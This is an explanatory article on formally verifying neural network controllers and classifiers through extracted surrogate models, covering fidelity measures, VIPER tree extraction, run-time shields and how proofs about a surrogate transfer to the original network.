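# Verifying a distilled or extracted surrogate in place of a neural network

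## Surrogates, fidelity and what a proof covers

A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers build to imitate a trained neural network, so that they can verify the surrogate when the network itself is too large or too irregular to analyse. It may be a decision tree, a set of rules, an automaton, a short program or a smaller network. A proof covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones, but it applies directly only to the surrogate. Whether it supports any conclusion about the network depends on how closely the two models match, which can be defined in several quite different ways.

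### Networks, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It computes in layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function called an activation. Much of the work on verification deals with one activation, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples, so the finished network comes without any statement of what it computes.

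Two small networks in Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) illustrate this. Each has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first, whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0, returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second, whose weights include 0.33, 0.2, −0.1 and 1.13, returns 3.049 on the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). These outputs are close to the maximum, but the weights don't show whether the network approximates the maximum on other inputs.

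Verifying a network starts with a property, which is a precise claim about a model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Robustness is a property (small changes to an image do not change its class), and so are many rules for controllers. "Recognises dogs" is too imprecise, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. For an example of a controller rule, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) worked with 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of its properties was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

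A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and searches for a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. Testing can also find counterexamples, but a test that finds none proves nothing about the inputs it skipped. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is either active on a given input, passing its value through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are active, the network becomes linear, and finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

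A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of that proof. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends one half of the result, membership in NP, to every piecewise linear activation, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide. These results describe the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, far too many to enumerate all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Katz and colleagues still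 proved several properties of them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that NP-hardness does not necessarily make a problem impractical to solve. But networks can have millions of parameters, and Sälzer and Lange trace the hardness to the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which is why verifying a smaller surrogate is appealing.

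### The surrogates and their history

Here f is the original network and g is the surrogate. Extraction is any method of obtaining g from f, whether by reading f's weights or only by querying f for outputs. Distillation is extraction by training g on f's outputs.

A decision tree tests the input against a series of conditions, such as whether the distance is below 20 m. Each result selects a branch until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The conditions along a path define exactly which inputs reach its leaf, so a verifier can check the tree one leaf at a time. A rule set expresses similar conditions as separate if-then statements. An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence one symbol at a time. This makes it a natural surrogate for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. A small network is the same kind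 of model as f with fewer units, and the same verifiers apply to it.

Researchers first extracted surrogate models so that people could read them. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined rule extraction as producing a description of a network that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. He wanted extraction algorithms to produce comprehensible output, stay faithful to the network, scale to large networks and work on any architecture. His reasons for wanting a readable model included validation, by which he meant that users gain confidence by inspecting the model, but they did not include formal proof.

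Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, the best known algorithm of that period, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle. It first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's labels. Then it grows a tree, always expanding the node with the largest estimated potential gain in agreement with the network. The estimate is the fraction of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the fraction of those on which the tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with at deeper nodes. TREPAN makes up for this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and labelling them with the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each split. A node becomes a leaf once, with high probability, the network assigns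 nearly all inputs there to one class.

Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes to keep them readable, and measured how often tree and network gave the same answer on test examples. The two agreed on 95.9% of examples for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7% for DNA promoters. Craven and Shavlik called these close approximations. That seems fair for a reader who wants the gist of what a network has learned, but much less adequate for someone who hopes to apply a proof about the tree to the network, because the two disagreed on about one in seven of the promoter examples. The cap matters too, since in some domains, as Craven and Shavlik acknowledged, only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity.

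One method from those years came closer to verification. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presented a procedure that could check whether a given rule was consistent with the network. According to Craven and Shavlik, it lacked a way to search for a concise set of rules worth checking.

Distillation came later, and *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) applied it to trees. Each inner node of the soft tree applies a learned filter to the input to compute the probability of taking the right branch, and each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions. The predictions carry more information than the labels because they give a probability for every class. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten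 digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the blend. The network reached 99.21%.

Frosst and Hinton wanted a model whose individual decisions a person could follow, so they proposed using the tree itself at test time and accepted the loss in accuracy. The tree is therefore their deployed model, and the network is used only to train it. They reported both models' accuracy but not how often the two agreed. Given those accuracies, the models must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test digits, the gap between their accuracies, and on at most 4.03%, the sum of their error rates.

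The same methods also suit a policy, a model that chooses an action in each state of a system. Craven had already extracted a TREPAN tree from a network that controlled elevators. Verification became an explicit aim with algorithms such as VIPER, which extracts decision-tree policies that a verifier can check.

### Three relations between a network and its surrogate

Fidelity is the share of sampled inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Craven and Shavlik measured it this way on the test set, though others use the term more loosely. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations of AI models. Their scheme includes fidelity as one of seven qualities, and they found no agreed protocol or set of metrics in the field.

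However carefully someone measures it, fidelity is the weakest of three relations that can hold between f and g:

- The two models are identical on a set X: f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.
- They lie within a uniform error bound ε on X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.
- They agree on a sample: f(x) = g(x) for some measured share of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ that someone drew.

If the surrogate g and the network f are identical on the input set X, any property proved for g on X also holds for f. If their outputs differ by at most ε everywhere on X, the proof still carries over provided that g satisfies the property with a margin larger than ε. If they are only known to agree on a sample of inputs, the proof carries over only for that sample.

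Bollig's small networks show how much these can differ. The network with the simple weights equals max(x₁, x₂) for every pair of numbers. The maximum can also be used as a surrogate for the network with the untidy weights, but there it has some error. Calculated from the weights, the largest error when both inputs lie between 0 and 10 is 0.853, at the point (10, 0), so 0.853 is a uniform error bound on that square. With no limit on the inputs there is no bound, because the error keeps growing with the first input. At (100, 0), for example, the network returns about 107.9. The three outputs quoted earlier miss the maximum by only 0.049, 0.026 and 0.21, and a person who saw only those might guess that the error never gets much above 0.2. None of those samples had a first input much larger than the second, which is where the network goes wrong.

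### A braking example

Suppose a car's controller uses a neural network to decide whether to brake from one number, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. An engineer extracts a decision tree from the network, and the tree's only rule is to brake when the obstacle is nearer than 20 m. The property to prove is that the controller brakes whenever the obstacle is nearer than 15 m. The proof for the tree takes one line, because every distance below 15 m is also below 20 m. But the network violates the property, because it acts exactly like the tree except between 9 and 10 m, where it does not brake.

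The models disagree on 1 m of the range from 0 to 100 m, so fidelity is 99% if we draw test distances uniformly from that range. This is higher than TREPAN achieved on any of its four data sets. The proof about the tree is correct, but the network is still unsafe, and 9.5 m is a counterexample.

The 99% figure depends heavily on the choice of range. The same two models have a fidelity of 95% over distances from 0 to 20 m, 93.3% over the 15 m that the property covers, and 100% from 20 to 100 m. Measured fidelity also depends on chance. A test of 100 random distances misses the gap about 37% of the time, and the engineer then records full agreement. A uniform error bound would have revealed the problem. If braking is 1 and not braking is 0, the models differ by 1 inside the gap, so the smallest valid ε is 1, a bound that any two such controllers satisfy.

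Uniform draws also don't resemble driving. A car approaching an obstacle passes through the distances in order, so every approach that gets from 10 m down to 9 m crosses the gap, however rare the gap was in the sample. But a car that starts to brake at 20 m and stops at 12 m never reaches it. Whether the fault leads to a collision depends on the closed loop, meaning the policy together with the system it controls, where each action affects the next state.

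Researchers disagree about which model the engineer should deploy and what must link that model to the proof. Some would deploy the tree, so that the proof covers the model that controls the braking. Others would deploy the network, but only after proving that it stays close enough to the tree for the property to carry over. Others would deploy the network and accept high measured agreement with the tree as evidence that the network is safe. Some refuse to count a proof about the tree as any evidence about the network.

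## Replacing the network with the extracted model

The most direct way to make a proof about the tree apply to the car is to have the tree control the car. If the engineer in the braking example does this, the network's fault between 9 and 10 m no longer matters, because the network no longer controls anything. The engineer also doesn't have to show that the tree and the network agree. A tree that differs from the network in every state is acceptable if it drives well and a verifier can prove the property for it.

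When the extracted model replaces the network, the network serves only as a teacher, but it can still help find a model that direct training misses. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared the two approaches on cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A tree extracted from a network scored the maximum of 200, while a tree learned without a network scored 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for an inverted pendulum whose controller could apply only weak forces. Reinforcement learning and random search both failed to find a safe linear controller, but a search guided by a trained network found one quickly.

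Bastani and colleagues, following earlier work on distillation, argue that networks do well because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent the same behaviour. If that is right, a network is useful during training and can be discarded afterwards. Two small control problems are weak support for such a general claim, and the tree they extracted for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, already had 9,757 nodes. But where a small tree does perform well, using it in place of the network avoids having to transfer a proof from one model to another.

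### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani and colleagues' VIPER algorithm applies to a controller that acts for T steps and collects rewards. VIPER requires the network f and a measure of how good each action is. Q(s, a) is the total reward if the controller takes action a in state s and follows f afterward. V(s) is the total reward if the controller follows f from state s onward, so V(s) = Q(s, f(s)). Some training methods produce an estimate of Q along with the network. For other networks, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action.

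VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in the system and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.
2. Label each recorded state s with the network's action f(s), and add the pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the reward at stake if the controller takes the worst possible action there.
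4. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in cross-validation.

Steps 1 and 2 come from DAGGER, an older imitation learning algorithm, and address a problem that arises only in a closed loop. A tree that imitates the network imperfectly will eventually take a slightly different action, which leads to a state the network would never have visited. If the training data contained only the network's runs, the tree would have no example to follow there, and one small error could lead to a larger one. Running the tree shows which states it reaches, and the network then supplies the right action for each.

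Step 3 is new in VIPER. In the braking example, it hardly matters whether the car brakes for a moment with 100 m of clear road ahead, so V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a) is close to zero and the state rarely enters the training set. At 9.5 m a wrong action may cause a crash, so the state enters it often. The tree therefore uses its limited branches where errors do serious harm. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to win every point at Atari Pong, whereas DAGGER with plain agreement as its target needed 7,967.

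The loss behind this weighting is

ℓ(s, g) = V(s) − Q(s, g(s)).

The loss is zero wherever the tree g picks the network's action. Elsewhere, it is the reward lost by following the tree for one step and the network from then on. The weight in step 3 is the largest value this loss can take in state s.

An example from the same paper shows how much this loss can differ from fidelity. The states lie in a row, and the controller starts in the middle. The network goes left and turns off just before the end, where it collects a reward of T. The far right end has a slightly smaller reward, T − α, with α between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes left matches the network in every state it passes through except the one where the network turns off, so it misses the turn and collects nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from the network in almost every state but collects T − α. The always-left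 policy has much higher fidelity, but the loss correctly ranks the always-right policy as better.

### The bound on expected cost

Write J(g) for the cost of a policy g, defined as minus the total reward it expects to collect over T steps. Bastani and colleagues first prove an identity: J(g) − J(f) equals T times the average of ℓ(s, g) over the states that g visits. Keeping the average loss small therefore keeps the surrogate's performance close to the network's. Their main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the policies g produced over N rounds satisfies

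J(g) ≤ J(f) + Tε + Õ(1),

as long as N is large enough, on the order of T² log(1/δ) times the square of the largest possible loss, up to logarithmic factors. The term Õ(1) is a constant, again up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is a training loss: the lowest average loss that any single model of the chosen type achieves on the states collected over all the rounds. It is not the uniform error bound, which has the same letter.

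The corresponding bound for DAGGER has uTε in place of Tε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, a single mistake can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T². VIPER's loss already includes the reward lost by each mistake, so its bound stays proportional to T if the surrogate is accurate in the states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

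None of this bounds safety, because J is an expectation and a rare disaster barely changes it. A controller that scores 200 in 999 out of 1,000 runs and drops the pole at once in the remaining run averages 199.8. That is 0.2 below a perfect controller, and the theorem allows a gap of that size. The theorem also compares g only with f, so if the network is unsafe, a surrogate that does just as well may be unsafe too.

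The theorem doesn't apply to the trees. Its proof needs a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which roughly means that a learner can improve steadily without getting stuck at a poor solution. The loss for a decision tree is not convex, and no known learning procedure for trees has the guarantee that the proof requires. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that refitting the tree with CART in each round is a heuristic. For someone who intends to deploy the tree, this matters less than it might seem, because the theorem would have guaranteed only good average performance, which tests can estimate. Any assurance of safety has to come from verifying the finished tree.

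### Proofs about Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for three systems, but how much they could prove varied considerably. The 769-node tree for Atari Pong reads seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which a separate step extracts from the screen images. It averaged 21 points, the maximum, over 50 games, as did the network it was trained to imitate. They had no mathematical model of the Atari game, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they checked its robustness, meaning how far the seven numbers can move from a given state before the tree changes its action. Every leaf of the tree corresponds to a set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the nearest state that reaches any given leaf. The robustness at the given state is the smallest distance to a leaf with a different action.

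This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had used on the ACAS Xu networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and gave no answer on the fifth within an hour. The tree's distances were accurate to 0.00001, while the Reluplex search stopped at 0.1. The tree had been extracted from a network that reads images, so Bastani and colleagues trained another network on the seven numbers for Reluplex to check. The times therefore compare checking a tree with checking a network for the same game, and they don't measure how robust the original network was.

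Toy Pong is more revealing because the property that matters could be stated and proved there. A ball bounces around a frictionless screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long moves along the bottom. The controller loses if the paddle misses the ball. The network averaged the maximum score of 250 time steps over 50 games. VIPER extracted a tree of only 31 nodes that also played perfectly.

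The property is that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. Bastani and colleagues used induction to try to prove it. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps, it will keep returning forever. They assumed that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, which makes 40 steps enough. The game follows linear rules within each region of its state space, and the tree picks a fixed action in each region, so the claim becomes a large formula of linear inequalities. They gave the formula's negation to Z3, a general-purpose solver, so any solution would be a game that the tree loses.

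Z3 found a counterexample that had not appeared in fifty perfect games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues then tried two repairs. The counterexample led them to a region where the tree's action was plainly poor, so they added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Separately, they left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 found no counterexample, which proves that the controller never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds. An advantage of deploying the tree is that it is easier to repair than a network. Lengthening the paddle worked because the proof covers the closed loop of controller and system, so a failure can be fixed by changing either one.

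In a footnote to this experiment, Bastani and colleagues report that they checked the counterexample on the original network, and the network did not lose that game. The extraction had introduced a fault that the network did not have. They add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other counterexamples. So the fault in the tree was not evidence of a fault in the network, and the proof for the repaired tree did not show that the network was free of faults. These limits don't matter to someone who deploys the repaired tree, but someone who wanted to deploy the network would have learned little more than that it did not lose one particular game.

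The cart-pole proof is much more limited. The tree has three nodes, one for a test and two for actions, and it scored the maximum of 200 while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays close to upright, but the proof covers only the first ten time steps, starts from states within 0.05 of the centre in each variable, and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the approximations and suggest that an inductive argument like the one for toy Pong might remove the time limit.

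They also wanted to prove stability, the property that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted another three-node tree from a different teacher, a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree is stable from every state within 0.03 of rest. No neural network was involved in producing it, but the result is still consistent with replacing the network, because if the surrogate is what runs, the best teacher is whichever one leads to a good surrogate that a verifier can handle.

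All the proofs about behaviour over time depend on a model of the system, and deploying the tree does not provide one. They also don't cover how the tree's inputs are produced. In a car, camera images have to be converted into a distance before the tree can compare it with 20 m. If another network does the conversion, the proof about the tree does not cover errors in that network's output.

### Trees that have to work together

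Replacing a network gets harder when several controllers act at once. A tree extracted from one agent's network learns to act alongside the other agents' networks, but if trees replace all of the networks, each tree has to act alongside other trees that imitate their networks imperfectly. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to this case with two algorithms. The simpler one, IVIPER, extracts a tree for each agent separately and treats the other agents' networks as part of the environment. The other, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. While it extends one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards training examples on which too few of those trees would act correctly.

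The comparison of IVIPER and MAVIPER used three simulated games and trees of at most six levels. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. Both of IVIPER's defenders based their actions mostly on the real target. MAVIPER's defenders usually took one target each, and their success rate against a range of opponents was 44 percentage points higher.

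Milani and colleagues meant to deploy the trees, so they measured how well the trees played rather than how often they matched the networks. When a single MAVIPER tree replaced one agent's network, the agent's team kept more than 75% of its original performance in every game at the greatest tree depth. This figure could exceed 100%, since a tree can play better than the network it learned from. Milani and colleagues did not prove any property of the trees, so their results show only how replacing a network with a tree affects performance.

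### Letting a verified program override the network

If that drawback is too great, one can keep the network running and have a verified surrogate take over when necessary. Zhu and colleagues built such an arrangement, called a shield, for systems with continuous states and actions. They need the shield because, as they state, a safety proof for the extracted program does not automatically carry over to the network.

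Their surrogate g is a short program made of linear formulas. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program returns −12.05η − 5.87ω as the control action. A random search adjusts the coefficients so that the program's actions stay close to the network's along simulated runs, with a large penalty for any run that enters an unsafe state. The verifier then looks for a polynomial E, known as a barrier certificate, that meets three conditions:

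- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every state s in which the system may start.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program's action takes the system from s to s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 form a safe region. The system starts inside it, the program never takes the system out of it, and it contains no unsafe state. If the verifier can't find a suitable polynomial, the algorithm shrinks the set of starting states and tries again. It then looks for a starting state that no proof covers yet and builds another linear formula for that part, repeating this until the pieces together cover every starting state. The finished program chooses a formula based on which safe region contains the current state. The procedure may never finish, but when it does, the proof covers runs of any length.

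At run time, the shield uses a model of the system to predict the next state under the network's proposed action. If that state lies in the safe region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action. Safety follows by induction. The system starts in the safe region, and each step keeps it there, either because the shield has checked the network's action or because the verifier has proved that the program's action will keep it there. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds regardless of the network's size or how well it was trained.

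The guarantee therefore covers the combination of network, program and check, but not the network alone. It also covers only the state of the system, so the network can still break rules about its actions. In the braking example, suppose that the safe region contains every state from which the tree can still stop the car, and that the brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. If the network fails to brake 9.5 m from the obstacle at 5 m/s, the shield does not intervene, because the car needs only 2.5 m to stop and the tree can still brake later. At the same distance and 9.5 m/s, the car needs about 9 m to stop. Another tenth of a second without braking would leave it only 8.55 m, so the tree takes over. The car never hits the obstacle, but the controller still violates the engineer's original property, which was to brake whenever the obstacle is nearer than 15 m.

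Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of the simpler ones, the network never failed and the shield never acted. In the other eight, the network failed when run alone, and the shield prevented every failure. The table lists six of these eight, with the average number of steps each controller took to bring the system to rest.

| System | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
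|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The last two columns compare a shielded network with a deployed surrogate. The surrogate program alone was slower in all 15 systems, and in the self-driving task it took three and a half times as long. This is the best argument for keeping the network, at least where speed matters. Keeping the shielded network required some extra computation, less than 10% in every system except the oscillator, where it was 21%.

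Frequent interventions can mean that the network is bad or that the shield is too cautious. In the platoon, the cause was the network, which often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row. In the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary. Higher-degree polynomials can describe a larger safe region and so interrupt the network less often, but they take longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut interventions by 4% and raised the overhead from 7% to 27%.

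### What the shield assumes about the system

Both the proof and the run-time check rely on equations for the system's dynamics. Zhu and colleagues derive these from physics and replace any non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations. Where the equations are unknown, they suggest inferring them from experiments. They divide time into steps of 0.01 seconds, hold the action constant during each step, and estimate the next state by assuming the system keeps changing at its current rate. They note that this estimate can be poor when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. The controller must also know the current state, because every prediction starts from it.

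The proof can allow for disturbances, such as a bend in the road, if they stay within known limits. Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances gives accurate limits. This assumption is weak because a normal distribution has no largest value, so disturbances will occasionally exceed any limit taken from it. The guarantee therefore holds only as often as disturbances stay within the limits.

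A shield has to be replaced when the system changes. Tests of this used a cart-pole with a pole 0.15 m longer, a heavier pendulum, and a car with an obstacle in front of it. In each case, building a new shield for the existing network took between 4 and 10 minutes, compared with at least 25 minutes to train one of these networks. For the car with the obstacle, the network alone failed 203 times in 1,000 runs, and the new shield intervened 108,320 times. Before a shield can be replaced, someone has to notice that the old equations no longer describe the system.

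Later work has relaxed some of these requirements and, in one case, part of the proof. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) wanted safety during training as well, when a network tries out actions that may be dangerous. A fixed shield can hold back learning because it forbids safe actions that its safe region leaves out. Their system, REVEL, therefore updates the shield as the network improves. It starts with a simple hand-built controller that a verifier has proved safe, and trains a network to imitate it. The network then learns by trial and error with the shield active. Next, REVEL fits a new piecewise linear controller to the improved combination of network and shield, accepting only controllers that it can prove safe. The cycle then repeats, without the verifier ever having to analyse the network.

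REVEL's run-time check is also stricter than that of Zhu and colleagues, which predicts one next state. REVEL computes a set containing every state that could follow, and lets the network act only if the whole set lies in the safe region. This handles disturbances properly, but it requires a worst-case formula that covers everything the real system can do. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments on ten control problems, REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where a standard method for safe learning did not, and it found better policies than a fixed shield allowed.

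Where no such formula exists, the guarantee must be weaker. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, learn a model of the system's next step from data, rigorously measure the model's uncertainty, and use both to build the shield. Their shields guarantee safety with some probability rather than with certainty. They tested the method on several nonlinear systems, including a spacecraft with a six-dimensional state.

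In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) aim to reduce the running time of shields. Their method, Aegis, replaces the polynomial check with a comparison of two commands. A linear controller computes its own command at every step, and if the network's command differs from it by more than a threshold λ (about 0.22 for a pendulum), the shield uses the linear command instead. On eight simulated systems, these shields added 2.2 times less running time than those of Zhu and colleagues and intervened 1.5 times less often on average. The linear controller is hardly a surrogate, because Shi and colleagues deliberately don't train it to resemble the network. The network may be unsafe, and a controller trained to imitate it could learn its faults.

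The safety proof covers the linear controller, but only for a linear approximation of the system estimated near its starting point. It does not cover the threshold λ, which an optimiser picks by running simulations and looking for a value that keeps both violations and unnecessary interventions low. The shielded systems had no violations in 1,000 runs each, while the networks alone averaged 79. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but a system that fails in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation.

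At run time, the threshold keeps the command reaching the system within λ of the linear controller's command, and a proof could use this uniform error bound. If the verifier had shown that the linear controller stays safe even when every command is off by as much as λ, the shielded network would be safe on the same model of the system. But Shi and colleagues verify the controller only with its own exact commands, so their proof does not allow for this difference.

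## When a proof about the surrogate also holds for the network

The verifier works on the surrogate g, which is easier to analyse than the network f. A second proof then accounts for the difference between g and f, so that the result also holds for f. Shi and colleagues left out this second proof, but anyone who wants to deploy f itself has to supply it.

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) state this as a rule with two premises: g satisfies the property, and if g satisfies the property, then so does f. Together, the premises imply that f satisfies the property. They are kept separate so that different tools can prove them. Because verifiers can have bugs, Elboher, Isac and colleagues also want each tool to produce a proof that an independent program can check. Their framework is work in progress and has not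 yet been evaluated, but the rule is general. In the braking example, the tree satisfies the property and the network does not, so the premise that links them must be false. Several relations between f and g would make that premise true.

### Equality and one-sided bounds

When f and g are equal on the input set X, every property of the outputs transfers as long as X contains all the inputs that the property covers. The braking tree and the network could differ beyond 15 m without affecting the proof, but they differ between 9 and 10 m, which the property covers.

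An exact surrogate adds no error of its own to the analysis. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows how to turn a network controller into a decision tree with identical behaviour. Controllers that choose from a short list of actions are especially hard to verify, because they tend to amplify the approximation errors made in computing which states the closed loop can reach.

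Many properties need less than equality. Suppose the property is an upper limit, f(x) ≤ c. If g never falls below f on X, then

f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ c,

so a proof that g stays below c is enough. The surrogate can be far above the network in places and the proof is still valid. The drawback is that g may exceed c where f does not, and then the verifier fails to prove something true. For a lower limit the inequality is reversed, and g must never rise above f.

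The braking property sets a lower limit on the output. If braking is 1 and not braking is 0, the output must be at least 1 at every distance below 15 m. At 9.5 m the tree returns 1 and the network returns 0, so the tree's output is higher than the network's and the condition fails.

This idea extends to over-approximations, which are surrogates that return a set of possible outputs that always includes the network's output. If every output in the set is safe, then the network is safe. A tree that returned "brake or don't brake" between 9 and 10 m would over-approximate the braking network, and the verifier could not prove the property for that tree. Some methods build over-approximations from the network's own weights in a way that guarantees the set includes the network's output.

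### Uniform error bounds and margins

A surrogate that is sometimes above the network and sometimes below it can still support a proof if its error has a known limit. Let ε be a uniform error bound on X, and suppose the verifier proves that g satisfies the limit with a margin of ε, so that g(x) ≤ c − ε. Then

f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε ≤ c.

A classifier needs twice the margin. It computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and the error can lower the top score while raising a rival's. If g's score for class i leads its score for every other class j by more than 2ε, then

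fᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) − ε > gⱼ(x) + ε ≥ fⱼ(x),

and the network picks the same class. Suppose the surrogate's two highest scores are 0.70 and 0.64. An error bound of 0.02 is small enough, since the lead of 0.06 exceeds 0.04. With a bound of 0.04, the network's scores could be 0.66 and 0.68, and the other class would win.

A decision tree whose leaves hold only class labels has no scores, so it has no lead to compare with 2ε. If the labels are written as 0 and 1, two such models either agree everywhere, so ε is 0, or differ by 1 somewhere, so ε is 1 and the bound allows either label. The braking tree, for example, returns exactly 1 where the property requires at least 1, so its margin is 0, while ε is 1.

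An engineer can get a margin by fitting the tree to a score that the network computes before it decides. Suppose the network brakes whenever this score is positive, and the tree predicts a score of 3 at every distance below 20 m. If the tree's error were at most 2, the network's score would be at least 1 there, and the network would always brake. But the real network's score is zero or less between 9 and 10 m, so any valid error bound is at least 3, which is too large to prove that the network always brakes.

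Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, used this condition on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each original has six hidden layers of 50 units, and each surrogate has two hidden layers of 10. They computed a value of ε for every pair, enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε, and checked whether the surrogate could reach the enlarged set. The surrogate could not reach it in 18 of the pairs, which proves one safety property for those 18 originals.

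The other nine checks were inconclusive. Full verification showed that six of those nine networks were safe and three were unsafe. The proof carried over for every safe network with ε of 0.0254 or less and failed for the rest, which all had ε of 0.0369 or more. Full checks of all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds, including 1,792 seconds for the nine unsettled networks. Checking the surrogates took only 13 seconds in total, but those nine networks still needed full checks, so using surrogates saved about a fifth of the time overall.

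### When disagreement is rare

Two models may differ a great deal on a few inputs and agree on all the others. Suppose that f and g disagree with probability at most δ when inputs come from a distribution D. If f violates the property on some input, either g violates it there too or the two disagree there. Therefore

P(f violates) ≤ P(g violates) + δ.

A proof about g makes the first term on the right zero, leaving δ. In the braking example, which meets this condition, δ is 1% for distances drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 m. The network violates the property with probability 1%, so the bound can't be improved. But the bound doesn't rule out consistent failure on particular inputs, such as a violation every time the distance is 9.5 m. It also applies only to D. For distances drawn from 9 to 10 m, the same network violates the property with probability 1. In practice, someone also has to estimate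 δ from samples, which adds uncertainty.

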